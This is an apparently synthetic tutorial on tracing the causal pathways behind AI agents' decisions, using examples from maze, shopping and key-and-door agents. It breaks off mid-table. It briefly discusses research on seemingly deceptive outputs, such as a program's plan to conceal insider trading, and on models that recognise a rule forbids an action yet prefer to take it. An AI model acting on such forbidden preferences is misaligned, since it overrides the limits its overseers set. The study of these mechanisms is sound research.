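# Causal pathway analysis: finding the chain of mechanisms behind an agent's decision

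## Why showing that something influences an agent is not enough

Causal pathway analysis is the study of how a feature of an agent's surroundings leads, step by step, to the agent's decision. An agent here is any system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a program that has learned to play a simple game or a language model that can click on web pages and run commands. A run is one complete sequence of an agent's observations, reasoning and actions. An ordinary experiment can show that a feature affects an agent's decisions, for instance that a "best seller" label changes what a shopping agent buys. Pathway analysis starts from that result and looks for the steps between the label and the purchase.

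Finding the chain of mechanisms behind a decision matters most when an agent malfunctions, because different causal chains can produce the same bad action, and a repair that fixes one may do nothing for another. The theory of causal models provides the ideas needed to state this precisely. It goes back to statistical work of the 1920s, and epidemiologists, economists and philosophers use it as much as computer scientists do.

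### Graphs, equations and interventions

A gas grill, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), illustrates most of the theory's basic parts. The knob sets the gas level, the gas level sets the flame if someone presses the igniter, and the flame cooks the meat. A diagram of this, called a causal graph, has four boxes in a row (knob, gas, flame, meat), with an arrow from each to the next and another from the igniter to the flame. The arrow from gas to flame means that changing the gas can change the flame when every other variable in the graph is held fixed at some suitable value.

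The arrows come from structural equations, rules that compute each variable from its immediate causes. If the knob runs from 0 (off) to 3 (high) and the igniter is either 0 or 1, the rule for the flame is flame = gas level × igniter. The graph shows only which variables enter which rule.

The knob acts on the meat through two intermediate variables, gas and flame. These are called mediators, and the chain from knob to gas to flame to meat is a causal pathway. Whether a cause counts as direct depends on which variables the analyst includes in the graph. If the graph leaves out gas and flame, it has a single arrow from knob to meat. That graph is correct, but it doesn't help anyone find out why the burner has stopped working.

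An intervention sets a variable from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it. The notation do(flame = 1) means replacing the equation for the flame with the constant 1 and leaving all other equations unchanged. One could do this physically by pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it. With the knob on high, the meat would ordinarily come out well done, but under do(flame = 1) it comes out rare. The knob stays on high because the change travels only forward along the arrows.

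If we add a thermometer to the lid, the diagram gains an arrow from the flame to the thermometer. Anyone who watches the grill for a summer will notice that high readings go with well-done meat, and could predict one from the other fairly well. But packing the thermometer in ice would lower the reading without leaving the meat raw. The flame is a confounder of the reading and the meat, which means it is a common cause that makes them vary together although neither affects the other. So P(well done | reading high), which we can learn by watching, can differ greatly from P(well done | do(reading high)), the probability after someone has forced the reading up.

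### Two agents in a maze of grass and sand

In *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*, Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind applied these methods to trained agents. They changed each agent's surroundings or moved the agent itself, without looking at the network inside.

The researchers model an agent as a loop. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the world, updates its memory, and acts based on that memory, which changes the world for the next step. Chance can enter at any of these points. The researchers moved all of it into one random seed, a number that settles every chance event in advance, so each step follows a fixed rule and a run with the same seed repeats exactly. Unlike experimenters who study people or animals, they can then rewind a run to any moment, replay it under another seed, or change the world or the agent's memory at a chosen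 step and start a new branch from there.

In a typical analysis, the analyst first experiments with the agent in a few test environments to form hypotheses. The analyst then picks a few variables, draws a causal graph, and estimates its probabilities from many simulated runs. Branches that the agent would never enter by itself need separate runs. The analyst can then use the finished model to predict the effects of interventions and check those predictions in the simulator.

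The simplest of the group's six examples is a T-shaped maze with a reward at one end of the crossbar. The floor is either grass or sand. Agent A learned in mazes where each floor type always went with the same reward side. Agent B learned in mazes with all four combinations of floor type and reward side. The causal graph has a hidden variable C, which is effectively the rule used to lay out the mazes, with one arrow to the reward's location and another to the floor type. Either of these may have an arrow to the end the agent picks.

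To find out which arrows exist, the researchers started from one of the two familiar mazes, decided at random whether to move the reward to the other end, and released the agent. Separately, they set the floor type at random. They based the estimates on 1,000 runs.

| What the researchers did | Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched, reward on the left | went left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
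| Watched, reward on the right | went right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Set the reward on the left | went left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Set the reward on the right | went right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Set the floor to grass | went left | 0.996 | 0.515 |
| Set the floor to sand | went right | 0.987 | 0.497 |

Both agents nearly always reach the reward, so watching them isn't enough to tell them apart. Intervening on the reward and the floor reveals the difference. When the researchers put the reward on the left, A goes left with probability 0.536. When they put it on the right, A still goes left with probability 0.527. Moving the reward therefore changes A's probability of going left by about one percentage point, and B's by 99. Changing the floor instead shifts A's probability by 98 points and B's by about one.

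(The description of the setup pairs sand with a reward on the left, while the results pair grass with left, so one of them has the labels swapped. The conclusion is the same either way.)

The arithmetic shows where watching goes wrong. The probability that the agent goes left once somebody has put the reward on the left is

P(left | grass, reward left) × P(grass) + P(left | sand, reward left) × P(sand).

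Here we weight each floor by its overall frequency, about one half. In runs that we only observe, each floor is weighted by its frequency among mazes with the reward on the left, which for agent A's mazes is 1 for grass and 0 for sand. The sand term, which would reveal the problem, therefore drops out. No analysis of the observed runs can recover it, because none of them has a sand floor and a reward on the left, so someone has to build that maze.

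The researchers started each estimate from a flat prior, which adds one imaginary run of each outcome, so no estimate reaches 1. An outcome that occurred in all of about 250 runs would get an estimate of 0.996. The researchers reported no confidence intervals, and gaps of a point or two in the table probably mean nothing, but gaps of 98 points are too large to dismiss.

A more serious limit is that the experiment could only confirm a suspicion somebody already had. Learning that the reward does not guide agent A does not reveal that the floor does. The floor is an obvious candidate in this maze, but Déletang and colleagues concede that this will not be so in general. They also concede that finding the right hypotheses takes ingenuity and a lot of labour, and that they do not know how to automate it.

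### What the maze experiment leaves open

The result for agent A is a single arrow from floor to turn, which covers every step along the way. There must be mediators, because the agent's loop lets the floor affect the action only through an observation and the agent's memory, with several layers of a neural network in between.

At least two chains of mechanisms would produce agent A's column of the table. The agent may use the floor type to estimate where the reward is and then head there, or the floor type may trigger a left or right turn without any such estimate. In the first case, the agent steers correctly towards the wrong place, and correcting the estimate might fix its behaviour. In the second, there is no estimate to correct, so the agent needs to learn the task again. The table gives no reason to prefer either explanation. When they turn to a later example with a key and a door,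 Déletang and colleagues make the general point that studying how surroundings influence behaviour had not isolated the chain of mechanisms behind a decision.

Work on today's agents often stops after showing that something influences the agent. Most of these agents are built on a language model, a neural network that produces text piece by piece. Software lets the model's text operate tools, such as a browser, and feeds the results back to the model. Researchers can look for a chain of mechanisms in two further places in such agents. One is the chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes before it answers or acts. The other is the model's activations, the numbers that the network computes internally while it processes an input.

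Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, built software that rewrites web pages before a shopping agent sees them. They varied prices, ratings and short labels, such as a claim of expert approval, across 17 models and more than 80,000 trials. Some agents' choices shifted by more than 90 percentage points, while those of people facing the same options shifted by roughly 4 to 10, depending on the factor. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, ran 3,600 agents on six newer models through a simulated grocery shop, with six choices each. Without any cue, the agents picked the target product about half the time, by design. When the shop preselected the product, agents with reasoning switched off picked it about 92% of the time, and agents with reasoning set high picked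 it about 86% of the time. When the page indicated that other shoppers preferred the product, they picked it 96% and 98% of the time, respectively.

The researchers controlled the cues, so there is little doubt that the cues influence the choice, but how they do so is much less clear. An agent might treat other shoppers' preferences as evidence that a product is good, or it might follow the cue because training with human feedback rewarded going along with what people seem to want. Halimeh and colleagues consider both kinds of explanation. They also suggest a mechanism for why larger and smaller models responded differently to reasoning, but note that they did not design the study to test it.

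### Why the chain matters

For some purposes, it is enough to know the total effect, which is the change in the outcome when the cause changes and everything downstream is free to respond. A shop owner who only wants to know whether removing a label will change sales to agents needs just this, and a randomised experiment measures it, as *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) points out. Someone who wants to explain a failure, predict behaviour in a new setting, or change something other than the original cause needs to know more.

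Different chains of mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gives an extreme case in which one coin flip determines whether a program outputs a plan to make an insider trade, and a second determines whether it outputs a plan to admit to it. A quarter of the time, the output is a plan to trade and hide it. This looks like deceit to an observer who sees only the output, but nothing in the program selects concealment for its effect on anyone.

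Real agents raise the same difficulty. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model moved through a small text grid with walls, a key and a locked door. A bad move could come from a wrong representation of the current position, a preference for the wrong destination, or a failure to turn correct information into the right move. In three illustrative cases, the agent walked into a wall although the same model, when asked about the same position, correctly answered that the way was blocked. More training in reading the grid seems unlikely to prevent such moves. But the model was asked separately from making the decision, so its correct answer does not prove that the information was available to it when it moved. Okcu and colleagues note that their measurements do not by themselves identify the cause of each failure.

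A null result also does not show that an agent ignores a feature, because the feature may act along paths that cancel. Pearl retells an example from 1976 about a birth-control pill that may cause blood clots (thrombosis). The pill also prevents pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of clots, so a trial could find a total effect near zero even though the pill's direct effect is harmful. In a population where fewer women were likely to become pregnant, the total effect would change while the pill's direct action on the blood stayed the same. Exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but near-cancellation is less of one, and with a limited number of runs an analyst cannot tell it from no effect.

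Halimeh and colleagues' data show a similar problem. On the log-odds scale they used, high reasoning weakened the influence of the preselected product by 0.63 and strengthened the influence of the social cue by 0.59. Anyone who averaged over the two cues to test whether more reasoning makes agents harder to sway would have found almost no effect. The cues were shown to separate agents, so the effects cancel in the average rather than inside one decision.

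Repairing an agent also takes more than knowing what influences it. In another of Pearl's examples, a drug causes headaches, patients take aspirin for them, and the aspirin may itself affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The drug's total effect is enough to decide whether to prescribe it while patients keep their present habits. But doctors can't decide from the total effect alone whether to discourage the aspirin, because doing so would change a link in the middle of the causal chain.

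Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, studied language models that correctly judge that a rule forbids an action and still prefer to take it. Making the models better at recognising forbidden actions helps only if that judgement influences what they do. Chen and colleagues tested this link by steering, which means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations. A direction that reliably pushed the judgement towards "block" barely changed the preference for the forbidden action. In the three models tested, its effect was 2.1%, 3.6% and 1.0% of the effect of a direction aimed at the action itself. Yet a simple classifier could still recover much of the information about the judgement from the activations at the point of action. The study measured preference as scores over a fixed list of possible tool calls in a simulated workspace and did not observe agents at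 work. If the result carries over to working agents, better recognition alone may change their behaviour little.

### Three questions to put to an experiment

To trace an agent's decision, some researchers rearrange the agent's surroundings, some reword its instructions, some edit its written reasoning or activations, and some replay failed runs from the middle. For each method, it helps to ask what the researchers changed, which link in the causal chain that change tested, and what it left untested.

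In the shopping experiments, the researchers changed the page and tested the overall effect on purchases. They did not test whether anything in the agents' written reasoning helped cause the purchase. Chen and colleagues changed the activations behind a judgement and tested whether the judgement affected the preference. Their weak result leaves open what produces the preference in an ordinary run. In the maze, Déletang and colleagues changed the reward's location and the floor, and tested how each affected the final turn. To separate the steps between floor and turn, someone would have to intervene on a variable between them, and choosing that variable already requires a guess about the chain.

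## How the effect carried by one path is defined, and when it can be measured

Once someone has guessed a variable that lies between a cause and an agent's decision, they can ask how much of the cause's effect passes through that variable and how much bypasses it. In linear systems, where each variable is a weighted sum of its causes, the effect carried by a path is the product of the weights along it. Agents are rarely linear, because one cue may matter only when another is present. The epidemiologists James Robins and Sander Greenland worked out the main idea for the general case in 1992, and Pearl later turned it into definitions that apply to any set of structural equations.

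### Total, direct and indirect effects

Suppose a shopping agent is deciding whether to buy a product that may carry a "best seller" label. Let A be 1 if the page shows the label and 0 if it doesn't. Let M be 1 if the agent opens the product's reviews, and Y be 1 if it buys the product. The label may affect the purchase through the reviews, along the path A → M → Y, or in some other way, which the graph shows as an arrow A → Y.

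Write Y(1) for what the agent would do in a given run under do(A = 1), and M(1) for whether it would open the reviews. Y(1, 0) is what it would do if we showed the label and kept the reviews shut. With E for the average over runs, the total effect is

TE = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)].

To isolate the direct effect, we hold the mediator still. If the software keeps the reviews shut in every run, any remaining effect of the label must have gone around them. This is the controlled direct effect, and it can differ for each value m at which we hold the mediator:

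CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)].

The natural direct effect instead leaves the mediator at whatever value it would have taken in that same run without the label:

NDE = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0)].

The expression Y(1, M(0)) is a nested counterfactual because it contains one counterfactual inside another. Pearl illustrates the difference between natural and controlled direct effects with a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the treatment works only together with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because the patient would take no aspirin without treatment, but the controlled direct effect with aspirin fixed at a normal dose is not zero. An American court used something close to the natural direct effect in a 1996 discrimination case, when it asked whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else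 had been the same.

The indirect effect has no controlled version. Holding M fixed cuts the path through M and leaves the direct arrow working. To do the reverse we would have to cut the arrow from A to Y, but no variable sits on that arrow for us to hold. Holding A fixed is no help either, because then nothing changes at all. Pearl's solution is to leave the label off and give the mediator the value that it would have had with the label on:

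NIE = E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0)].

If nothing confounds the label, the reviews and the purchase, we can compute both natural effects from ordinary averages:

NDE = Σₘ (E[Y | A=1, m] − E[Y | A=0, m]) × P(m | A=0)

NIE = Σₘ E[Y | A=0, m] × (P(m | A=1) − P(m | A=0))

The direct effect is the average of the controlled effects, weighted by how often each value of the mediator occurs without the label. For the indirect effect, the label stays off for the purchase, and only the frequencies of the mediator's values change.

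### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Assume no confounding.

| | Chance of buying, reviews shut | Chance of buying, reviews open | Chance of opening the reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Label | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Four averages are enough for everything else:

- E[Y(0)] = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14
- E[Y(1)] = 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.69
- E[Y(1, M(0))] = 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34
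- E[Y(0, M(1))] = 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.24

The total effect is 0.69 − 0.14 = 0.55. The natural direct effect is 0.34 − 0.14 = 0.20 and the natural indirect effect is 0.24 − 0.14 = 0.10. The direct and indirect effects add up to 0.30, which is 0.25 less than the total effect.

The missing part of the effect is the interaction between the two paths. The label raises the chance of buying by 0.1 when the reviews are shut and by 0.6 when they are open, a difference of 0.5. It also raises the chance that the agent opens the reviews by 0.5, so the interaction is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This part needs both paths at once, because the label has to get the agent to open the reviews and also influence the agent after it has read them.

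We can also measure the indirect effect with the label on, by comparing E[Y(1)] with E[Y(1, M(0))]. This gives 0.69 − 0.34 = 0.35, which is the earlier 0.10 plus the whole interaction. The share of the label's effect that goes through the reviews is therefore 18% if we hold A at 0 (label off) and 64% if we hold it at 1 (label on). Both figures are correct, but they describe different interventions. If a developer keeps the label but stops it from influencing whether the agent opens the reviews, purchases fall by 0.35. If a shop sends as many agents to the reviews as the label would, but without showing the label, purchases rise by 0.10.

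The literature uses both conventions. Pearl defines the indirect effect with the cause held at its old value. The total effect then equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from label to no label, which here is 0.10 − (−0.45) = 0.55. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (Shpitser, 2012) holds the cause at its new value instead, so that the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (Steen and Vansteelandt, 2018) also describes a three-way split that reports the interaction separately. The three-way split seems preferable for an agent, since a large interaction is itself a finding about how the agent works.

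In a linear model without interaction, the conventions agree, and the indirect effect is the weight of A on M times the weight of M on Y. Psychologists have relied heavily on this product. Shpitser cites a count in which about 60% of recent papers in leading social psychology journals contained at least one mediation test, and warns that the usual regression methods give misleading results when there are interactions, non-linear effects or hidden confounders. An agent that makes yes-or-no choices with a neural network is likely to have at least interactions and non-linear effects.

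### Two real links that carry no effect

Even flawless experiments showing that A changes M and that M changes Y do not prove that A changes Y through M.

The label can change how much the agent reads, and how much the agent reads can change whether it buys, even if the label never changes whether it buys. Suppose the mediator M is 0 if the agent reads no reviews, 1 if it reads only the first page of them, and 2 if it reads them all. The last page mentions a discount, and the agent buys only if it reads that page. Without the label it reads no reviews, and with the label it reads only the first page, so it doesn't buy in either case. In the formula for the indirect effect, the label moves probability from M = 0 to M = 1, and the chance of buying is the same at both, so the terms cancel and the indirect effect is zero.

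Philosophers describe this by saying that causation is not transitive. An experimenter should therefore test the second link at the mediator values that the cause actually produces. If the experimenter instead forces the agent to read every review, they will find a strong effect on purchases, even though the label never leads the agent to read that many.

Even with a two-valued mediator, multiplying the average effects of the two links can give the wrong indirect effect if the links hold in different runs. Suppose half the agent's tasks involve groceries and half electronics. For groceries, the label makes the agent open the reviews, but its decision doesn't depend on them. For electronics, the agent never opens the reviews on its own, with or without the label, and it buys only if it is made to read them. Averaged over tasks, the label raises review-opening by 0.5, and forcing the reviews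 open raises purchases by 0.5. Multiplying these gives an indirect effect of 0.25, but the true indirect effect is zero in every run.

The type of product confounds M and Y here. Randomising the label doesn't remove this confounding, and neither does randomising the reviews in a second experiment. Steen and Vansteelandt explain that the size of an indirect effect depends on whether the individuals whose mediator responds strongly to the cause are also those whose outcome responds strongly to the mediator. If we record the type of product, we can compute the effect separately for groceries and electronics and get the right answer. But this works only for confounders that the cause doesn't affect, and agents often have several mediators that affect one another.

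### One path among several

Steen and Vansteelandt use a trial in which researchers invited 1,249 unemployed people to workshops on job searching and sent another 552 a booklet. The researchers expected the workshops (A) to raise people's confidence (L) and their chances of finding a job (M), and so reduce symptoms of depression (Y). Confidence may also help people find a job, so there are four possible paths from the workshops to the symptoms: A → Y, A → L → Y, A → M → Y and A → L → M → Y.

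Pearl defines the effect along a chosen path by changing what each structural equation receives. Along the arrows of the chosen path, an equation receives the values that follow from the change in the cause. Along every other arrow, it receives the value that its input would have had without the change. For A → M → Y alone, this gives the outcome

Y(0, L(0), M(1, L(0))).

The innermost term sets confidence to the value it would have without the workshop. Employment then takes the value it would have if the workshop acted on it directly but left confidence unchanged. The workshop affects symptoms only through that employment status. The path-specific effect is the average of this outcome minus E[Y(0)].

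For A → L → M → Y alone, the outcome is Y(0, L(0), M(0, L(1))). For the same person, confidence now takes the value L(1) in the equation for employment but L(0) in the equation for symptoms. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call such a variable a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story. A recanting witness is any variable on a chosen path, other than the cause, from which both a chosen path and an unchosen path continue to the outcome. They proved that in a graph without hidden common causes, experiments can determine a path-specific effect if and only if there is no recanting witness.

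Their example concerns the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia and headaches. Patients take antibiotics for the pneumonia and painkillers for the headaches, and both affect survival. Pneumonia also affects survival directly, but headaches do not. Suppose we want to know how AZT would affect survival if patients' use of painkillers stayed as it would be without AZT. Experiments can answer this because headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so no variable has to take two values at once. Experiments can't answer the same question about antibiotics, because pneumonia would have to take its AZT value for its direct effect on survival and its value without AZT for its effect on antibiotics.

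The proof uses two models that no experiment can distinguish. In both, A affects R, and R affects Y both directly and through V, which makes R the recanting witness for the path A → R → V → Y. A hidden background variable, equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, determines how R responds to A.

| Background value | Model 1: R if A = 0 | Model 1: R if A = 1 | Model 2: R if A = 0 | Model 2: R if A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
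| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In both models, R is 1 with probability 2/3 when A = 0 and 1/3 when A = 1. V copies R, and Y is 1 if R is 1, V is 1, or a fair coin lands heads. Every experiment that sets some of these variables and records the others gives the same frequencies in both models.

Suppose the change from A = 0 to A = 1 is transmitted only along the path through V. The equation for Y then receives R(0) directly and R(1) through V. In model 1, one of these values is always 1, so Y is always 1. In model 2, both are 0 when the background value is 3, so Y is 1 with probability 5/6. Without any change in A, Y is 1 with probability 5/6 in both models. The path therefore carries an effect of 1/6 in model 1 and none in model 2. The effects differ because A flips R in every individual in model 1 but in only a third of them in model 2, and we can't tell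 from group frequencies which model is correct.

Some restrictions on the form of the equations, such as linearity, allow path effects to be computed even with a recanting witness. Hidden common causes create further problems, and Shpitser extended the criterion to cover them. A district is a set of variables linked to one another by hidden common causes. If the cause enters one district both by a chosen path and by a path outside the choice, the district is recanting and experiments can't determine the effect. This can happen with a single mediator. In the groceries-and-electronics example, if nobody records the type of product, M and Y form one district. The label enters it through M on one path and through Y on the other.

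A hidden common cause does not prevent us from computing the effect carried by the chosen paths if, for each district, the treatment's arrows into it are either all on those paths or all off them. Shpitser considers HIV patients who take their medicine less regularly because of side effects. A patient's general health, which nobody measures, affects both how toxic the medicine is for them and whether they survive. This puts toxicity and survival in one district and adherence in another. We can still compute the effect that runs from the medicine to adherence without passing through toxicity, and then to survival, because the medicine's arrows into the first district are all off the chosen paths and its arrows into adherence are all on them.

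### Quantities that no trial can observe

Some statisticians reject natural effects because nobody can observe Y(1, M(0)) in a patient. The patient would have to be treated to give Y its input and untreated to give M its value. Robins and Greenland pointed out that measuring it would require testing the same people under both conditions, and a treated patient can't go back to being someone who was never treated.

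The formulas given earlier get around this by assuming that M(0) carries no information about Y(1, m), so knowing how someone's mediator would behave without treatment doesn't help us predict how their outcome would behave with it. No trial can check this, since nobody is ever in both situations. Steen and Vansteelandt note that analysts often make the assumption without noticing. Anyone who writes down structural equations with independent noise terms has already made it. Robins prefers a weaker kind of causal model, in which some experiment could in principle refute each assumption. In that kind of model, the natural direct effect generally has no determinate value. The dispute is also about what the effect means, because it's unclear what the number would predict if nobody can describe an action that would block the treatment's effect on the mediator and leave the rest alone.

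Robins, Richardson and Shpitser avoid nested counterfactuals by splitting the treatment into two parts that could be set separately. One part acts only on the mediator, and the other acts on the outcome by other routes. The quantity Y(1, M(0)) then becomes the result of an ordinary experiment in which the part that acts on the mediator is off and the other part is on.

A placebo trial works this way. A patient who takes a drug receives an active chemical and knows that they may have received it. The knowledge affects the patient's expectations, and the chemical is assumed not to. Comparing the drug with a placebo changes the chemical and holds the knowledge fixed, so it measures the effect that bypasses expectations without having to measure expectations. The split fails if side effects reveal to patients that they are on the real drug, which is why some trials use active placebos that imitate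 the side effects. Steen and Vansteelandt find it hard to imagine a version of the job-search workshops that would affect only employment, or only mood.

Splitting the cause fits well with Avin and colleagues' result on measurable path effects. Whenever there is no recanting witness, the effect equals one defined only by whether each arrow leaving the cause carries the new value or the old one. Separate parts of the cause would let different arrows carry different values.

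A shopping page is easier to split than a workshop. The shop could show the label in the list of search results, where the agent decides whether to open the reviews, and remove it from the page where the agent decides whether to buy. With the numbers from the worked example, the agent should then buy 24% of the time, provided the label in the list affects the purchase only through the reviews. An agent that remembers the label would violate this assumption, but here we can test it by forcing the reviews open or shut and checking whether the label in the list still changes purchases.

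### When the subject is a program

As Shpitser mentions, the objection that nobody can be both treated and untreated doesn't apply if one can return the subject to its state before the intervention. This is rarely possible with patients, but it can be routine with a program, as it was in the maze, if the analyst controls the random seed.

To obtain Y(1, M(0)) for the shopping agent, the analyst runs it without the label and records whether it opens the reviews. The analyst then restarts it from the same seed with the label on, forces the reviews to be open or shut as recorded, and notes whether the agent buys. Averaging the results over many seeds gives the natural direct effect plus the baseline, without assuming that M(0) and Y(1, m) are independent. In the groceries and electronics example, the corresponding procedure for the indirect effect correctly gives zero, even if the analyst has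 never considered product type relevant.

A fixed seed also removes the recanting witness problem. Avin and colleagues explain that measurement fails in their two models because an experimenter can't hold the hidden background value constant, which a fixed seed does. Two runs from the same seed, one with A = 0 and one with A = 1, show whether R flips, and a few dozen such pairs would distinguish model 1 from model 2. To measure the path through V, the analyst records V in the run with A = 1 and inserts it into the run with A = 0. Activation patching makes the same kind of substitution with the numbers inside a neural network.

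However, the seed has to cover everything that varies. A live website may change between two runs, and a language model reached over the internet may not accept a seed. Also, if the program draws all its random numbers from one stream and the label makes the agent take an extra step, every later number is used for a different event. The same event can then turn out differently in the two runs even though they share a seed. Giving each chance event its own seed avoids this.

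Even with reruns, the analyst still has to decide which question to ask, and therefore whether to use the 0.10 or the 0.35 from the worked example. Forcing a run can also make the experiment measure something that never happens in ordinary use. For example, an agent that tries to open the reviews and finds them blocked may react to the blockage.

Researchers also still have to choose the variables. If M records only whether the agent opened the reviews, forcing them open doesn't reproduce which reviews it read. In the grass-and-sand maze, fixing the seed could not have shown the researchers which variable to look for between the floor and the turn.

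## Experiments on the environment: agents with a key, a door and a remembered cue

In two further examples, Déletang and colleagues intervened on a variable that comes between a feature of the surroundings and the agent's final move. In one, an agent walks down a corridor with a cue at its start, and the variable is the agent's position near the far end. In the other, an agent has to get through a door, and the variable is whether it picks up a key. As in the grass-and-sand maze, the researchers did not alter the network.

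### A push in the corridor

The corridor is wide and ends in a T-junction, with a reward at one end of the crossbar. A tile at the start is grass if the reward is on the left and sand if it is on the right. The agent sees only one tile around its body, so it loses sight of the cue long before the turn. It could keep the cue in its internal memory. It could also move to the left wall as soon as it sees grass and follow that wall to the end, in which case its position carries the information and it needs no memory.

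The researchers compared two agents, one with a memory layer, which passes numbers from one time step to the next, and one without. In their causal graph, one path runs from the cue to the agent's position (left or right half of the corridor) and then to the end it reaches. A possible second arrow, from the cue straight to the end, stands for every route that bypasses position, including internal memory. The agent saw the cue and walked freely, but in a random half of the runs the researchers pushed it to the opposite wall shortly before the junction.

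| Cue and intervention | Outcome | Agent with memory | Agent without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass, no push | walked on the left | 0.984 | 0.991 |
| Sand, no push | walked on the right | 0.996 | 0.985 |
| Grass, no push | ended on the left | 0.996 | 0.990 |
| Sand, no push | ended on the right | 0.996 | 0.977 |
| Grass, pushed to the right | ended on the left | 0.996 | 0.107 |
| Sand, pushed to the left | ended on the right | 0.996 | 0.004 |

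Without the push, the two agents look almost the same. Both find the reward and walk on the side where it is, so even the agent with memory has a position that accurately matches the cue. The push shows that only the other agent depends on its position to choose correctly. In the terms of the previous section, the push holds the mediator, position, fixed, and any remaining influence of the cue is a controlled direct effect. For the agent with memory, this is practically the cue's whole effect.

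The other agent cannot store the cue internally, so the researchers knew in advance that it must use its surroundings to remember it. This makes the agent a good check on the method, because a push that failed to disturb it would be useless as a test.

The figure of 0.107 is odd, though. With the flat prior used for these estimates, it corresponds to about 26 correct runs out of 250, and an agent without memory can't have got those runs right by remembering the cue after the push. Agents that saw sand, and so nearly always walked on the right by themselves, ended on the left only about 2% of the time. So an agent pushed to the right half behaves a little differently from one that walked there, although the causal model records both as "right". Perhaps the push left the agent on a tile that it seldom reaches by itself. The position variable was slightly too coarse for this experiment, but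 that does no harm here because the other gaps are so large.

The test doesn't show what the agent with memory has stored. The agent may have stored the cue, the end it was heading for, or the wall it had been following, and any of these would bring it back after a push. An analyst could test the last possibility by forcing the agent along the wrong wall from the first step, so that it never follows the right one. But rearranging this maze in any way can't distinguish a stored cue from a stored destination, because each cue goes with exactly one destination.

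### Agents that could remember but rely on position

Checking whether the agent has a memory can't replace the push, because an agent with a memory may not need to use it. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) showed this in *Bad Habits*. They trained agents in a similar maze, where a green or purple signal at the start indicates the correct goal. The network's input included past observations, so the signal stayed available throughout. But once an agent always takes the shortest path, it passes through the upper cells after one signal and the lower cells after the other, so its location is enough to choose the goal.

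To test for this, the researchers put ice in the middle of the maze, which makes the agent slip between the upper and lower cells. They trained the agents with PPO, a common method that learns only from runs of the agent's current version. At first, scores rose in both the ordinary and icy mazes. Then the agents settled on one route per signal, and their scores on ice began to fall while those in the ordinary maze stayed high. The same agent can therefore pass a push test halfway through training and fail it at the end, without any change in its ordinary performance that would reveal the difference.

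Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding, because the agent's own behaviour creates the correlation between location and signal. When the trained agent reaches the green goal, it always receives a reward of +1. Under do(location = green goal), the reward may be +1 or −1, since the signal could have been either colour. In the grass-and-sand maze, by contrast, the misleading correlation came from how the training mazes were laid out.

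Agents trained with DQN, which also learns from stored older runs, kept their scores on ice when the store held 100,000 steps but developed the habit too when it held 10,000. Replacing 20% of a PPO agent's actions with random ones prevented the habit in this maze but not in another, where the agent had to fetch a key.

An agent's surroundings can also serve as part of its memory without anyone intending it. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents to find a goal in a 13 × 13 grid, with or without a visible path on the floor. With the shortest path visible, an agent with 16 adjustable numbers per action collected more reward than an agent with 64 did without it. They call this external memory, which they define by how much internal capacity an agent needs when such traces are missing. But a visible shortest path also shows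 the agent where to go, so part of the saving in capacity may have little to do with the past. In another experiment, the path formed while the agent was learning, which is closer to a trail of breadcrumbs. These average scores indicate that the surroundings replace some internal capacity, but testing what a particular decision depended on requires an intervention in the middle of a run, like the push.

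*Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) uses a more recent version of the key maze, in which the agent can see at every step whether it holds the key. The key is at one end of a corridor and the door is at the other. During training, the agent always starts near the key, so it always has the key by the time it is close to the door. If an agent that relies on this starts a test next to the door without the key, it walks up to the door and gets no reward.

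Whether the habit formed depended on which quantity the agents learned from. Some of Suau's agents learned from the total reward that followed each action, and they failed such tests. Others learned from the advantage, which is that total minus the average for all situations that the network treats as the same. Suau proved that the advantage contains a factor of one minus a case's frequency. Suppose the network ignores the key, and in 99 of 100 visits to the cell by the door the agent has the key and moves towards the door. This common case gets a factor of 0.01 and the one visit without the key gets 0.99, so the rare visit counts for much more in training. Agents that learned from the advantage coped with unfamiliar starting points.

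### From the door to the key to the reward

Déletang and colleagues' main example of a causal pathway also uses a room with a key and a door, but here the door is sometimes open. The reward is behind the door, so an agent needs the key only if the door is closed. The agent's starting position, the key's location and the state of the door are random.

Agent A learned in rooms of both kinds. Agent B learned only in rooms with a closed door and always collects the key, even when it doesn't need it. Both get the reward in nearly all runs. The researchers wanted to know whether the state of the door affects the reward along the path door → key → reward. They first tested the link from key to reward.

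| What the researchers did | Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched, agent took the key | reward | 0.974 | 0.993 |
| Watched, agent left the key | reward | 0.989 | 0.445 |
| Made the agent take the key | reward | 0.979 | 0.993 |
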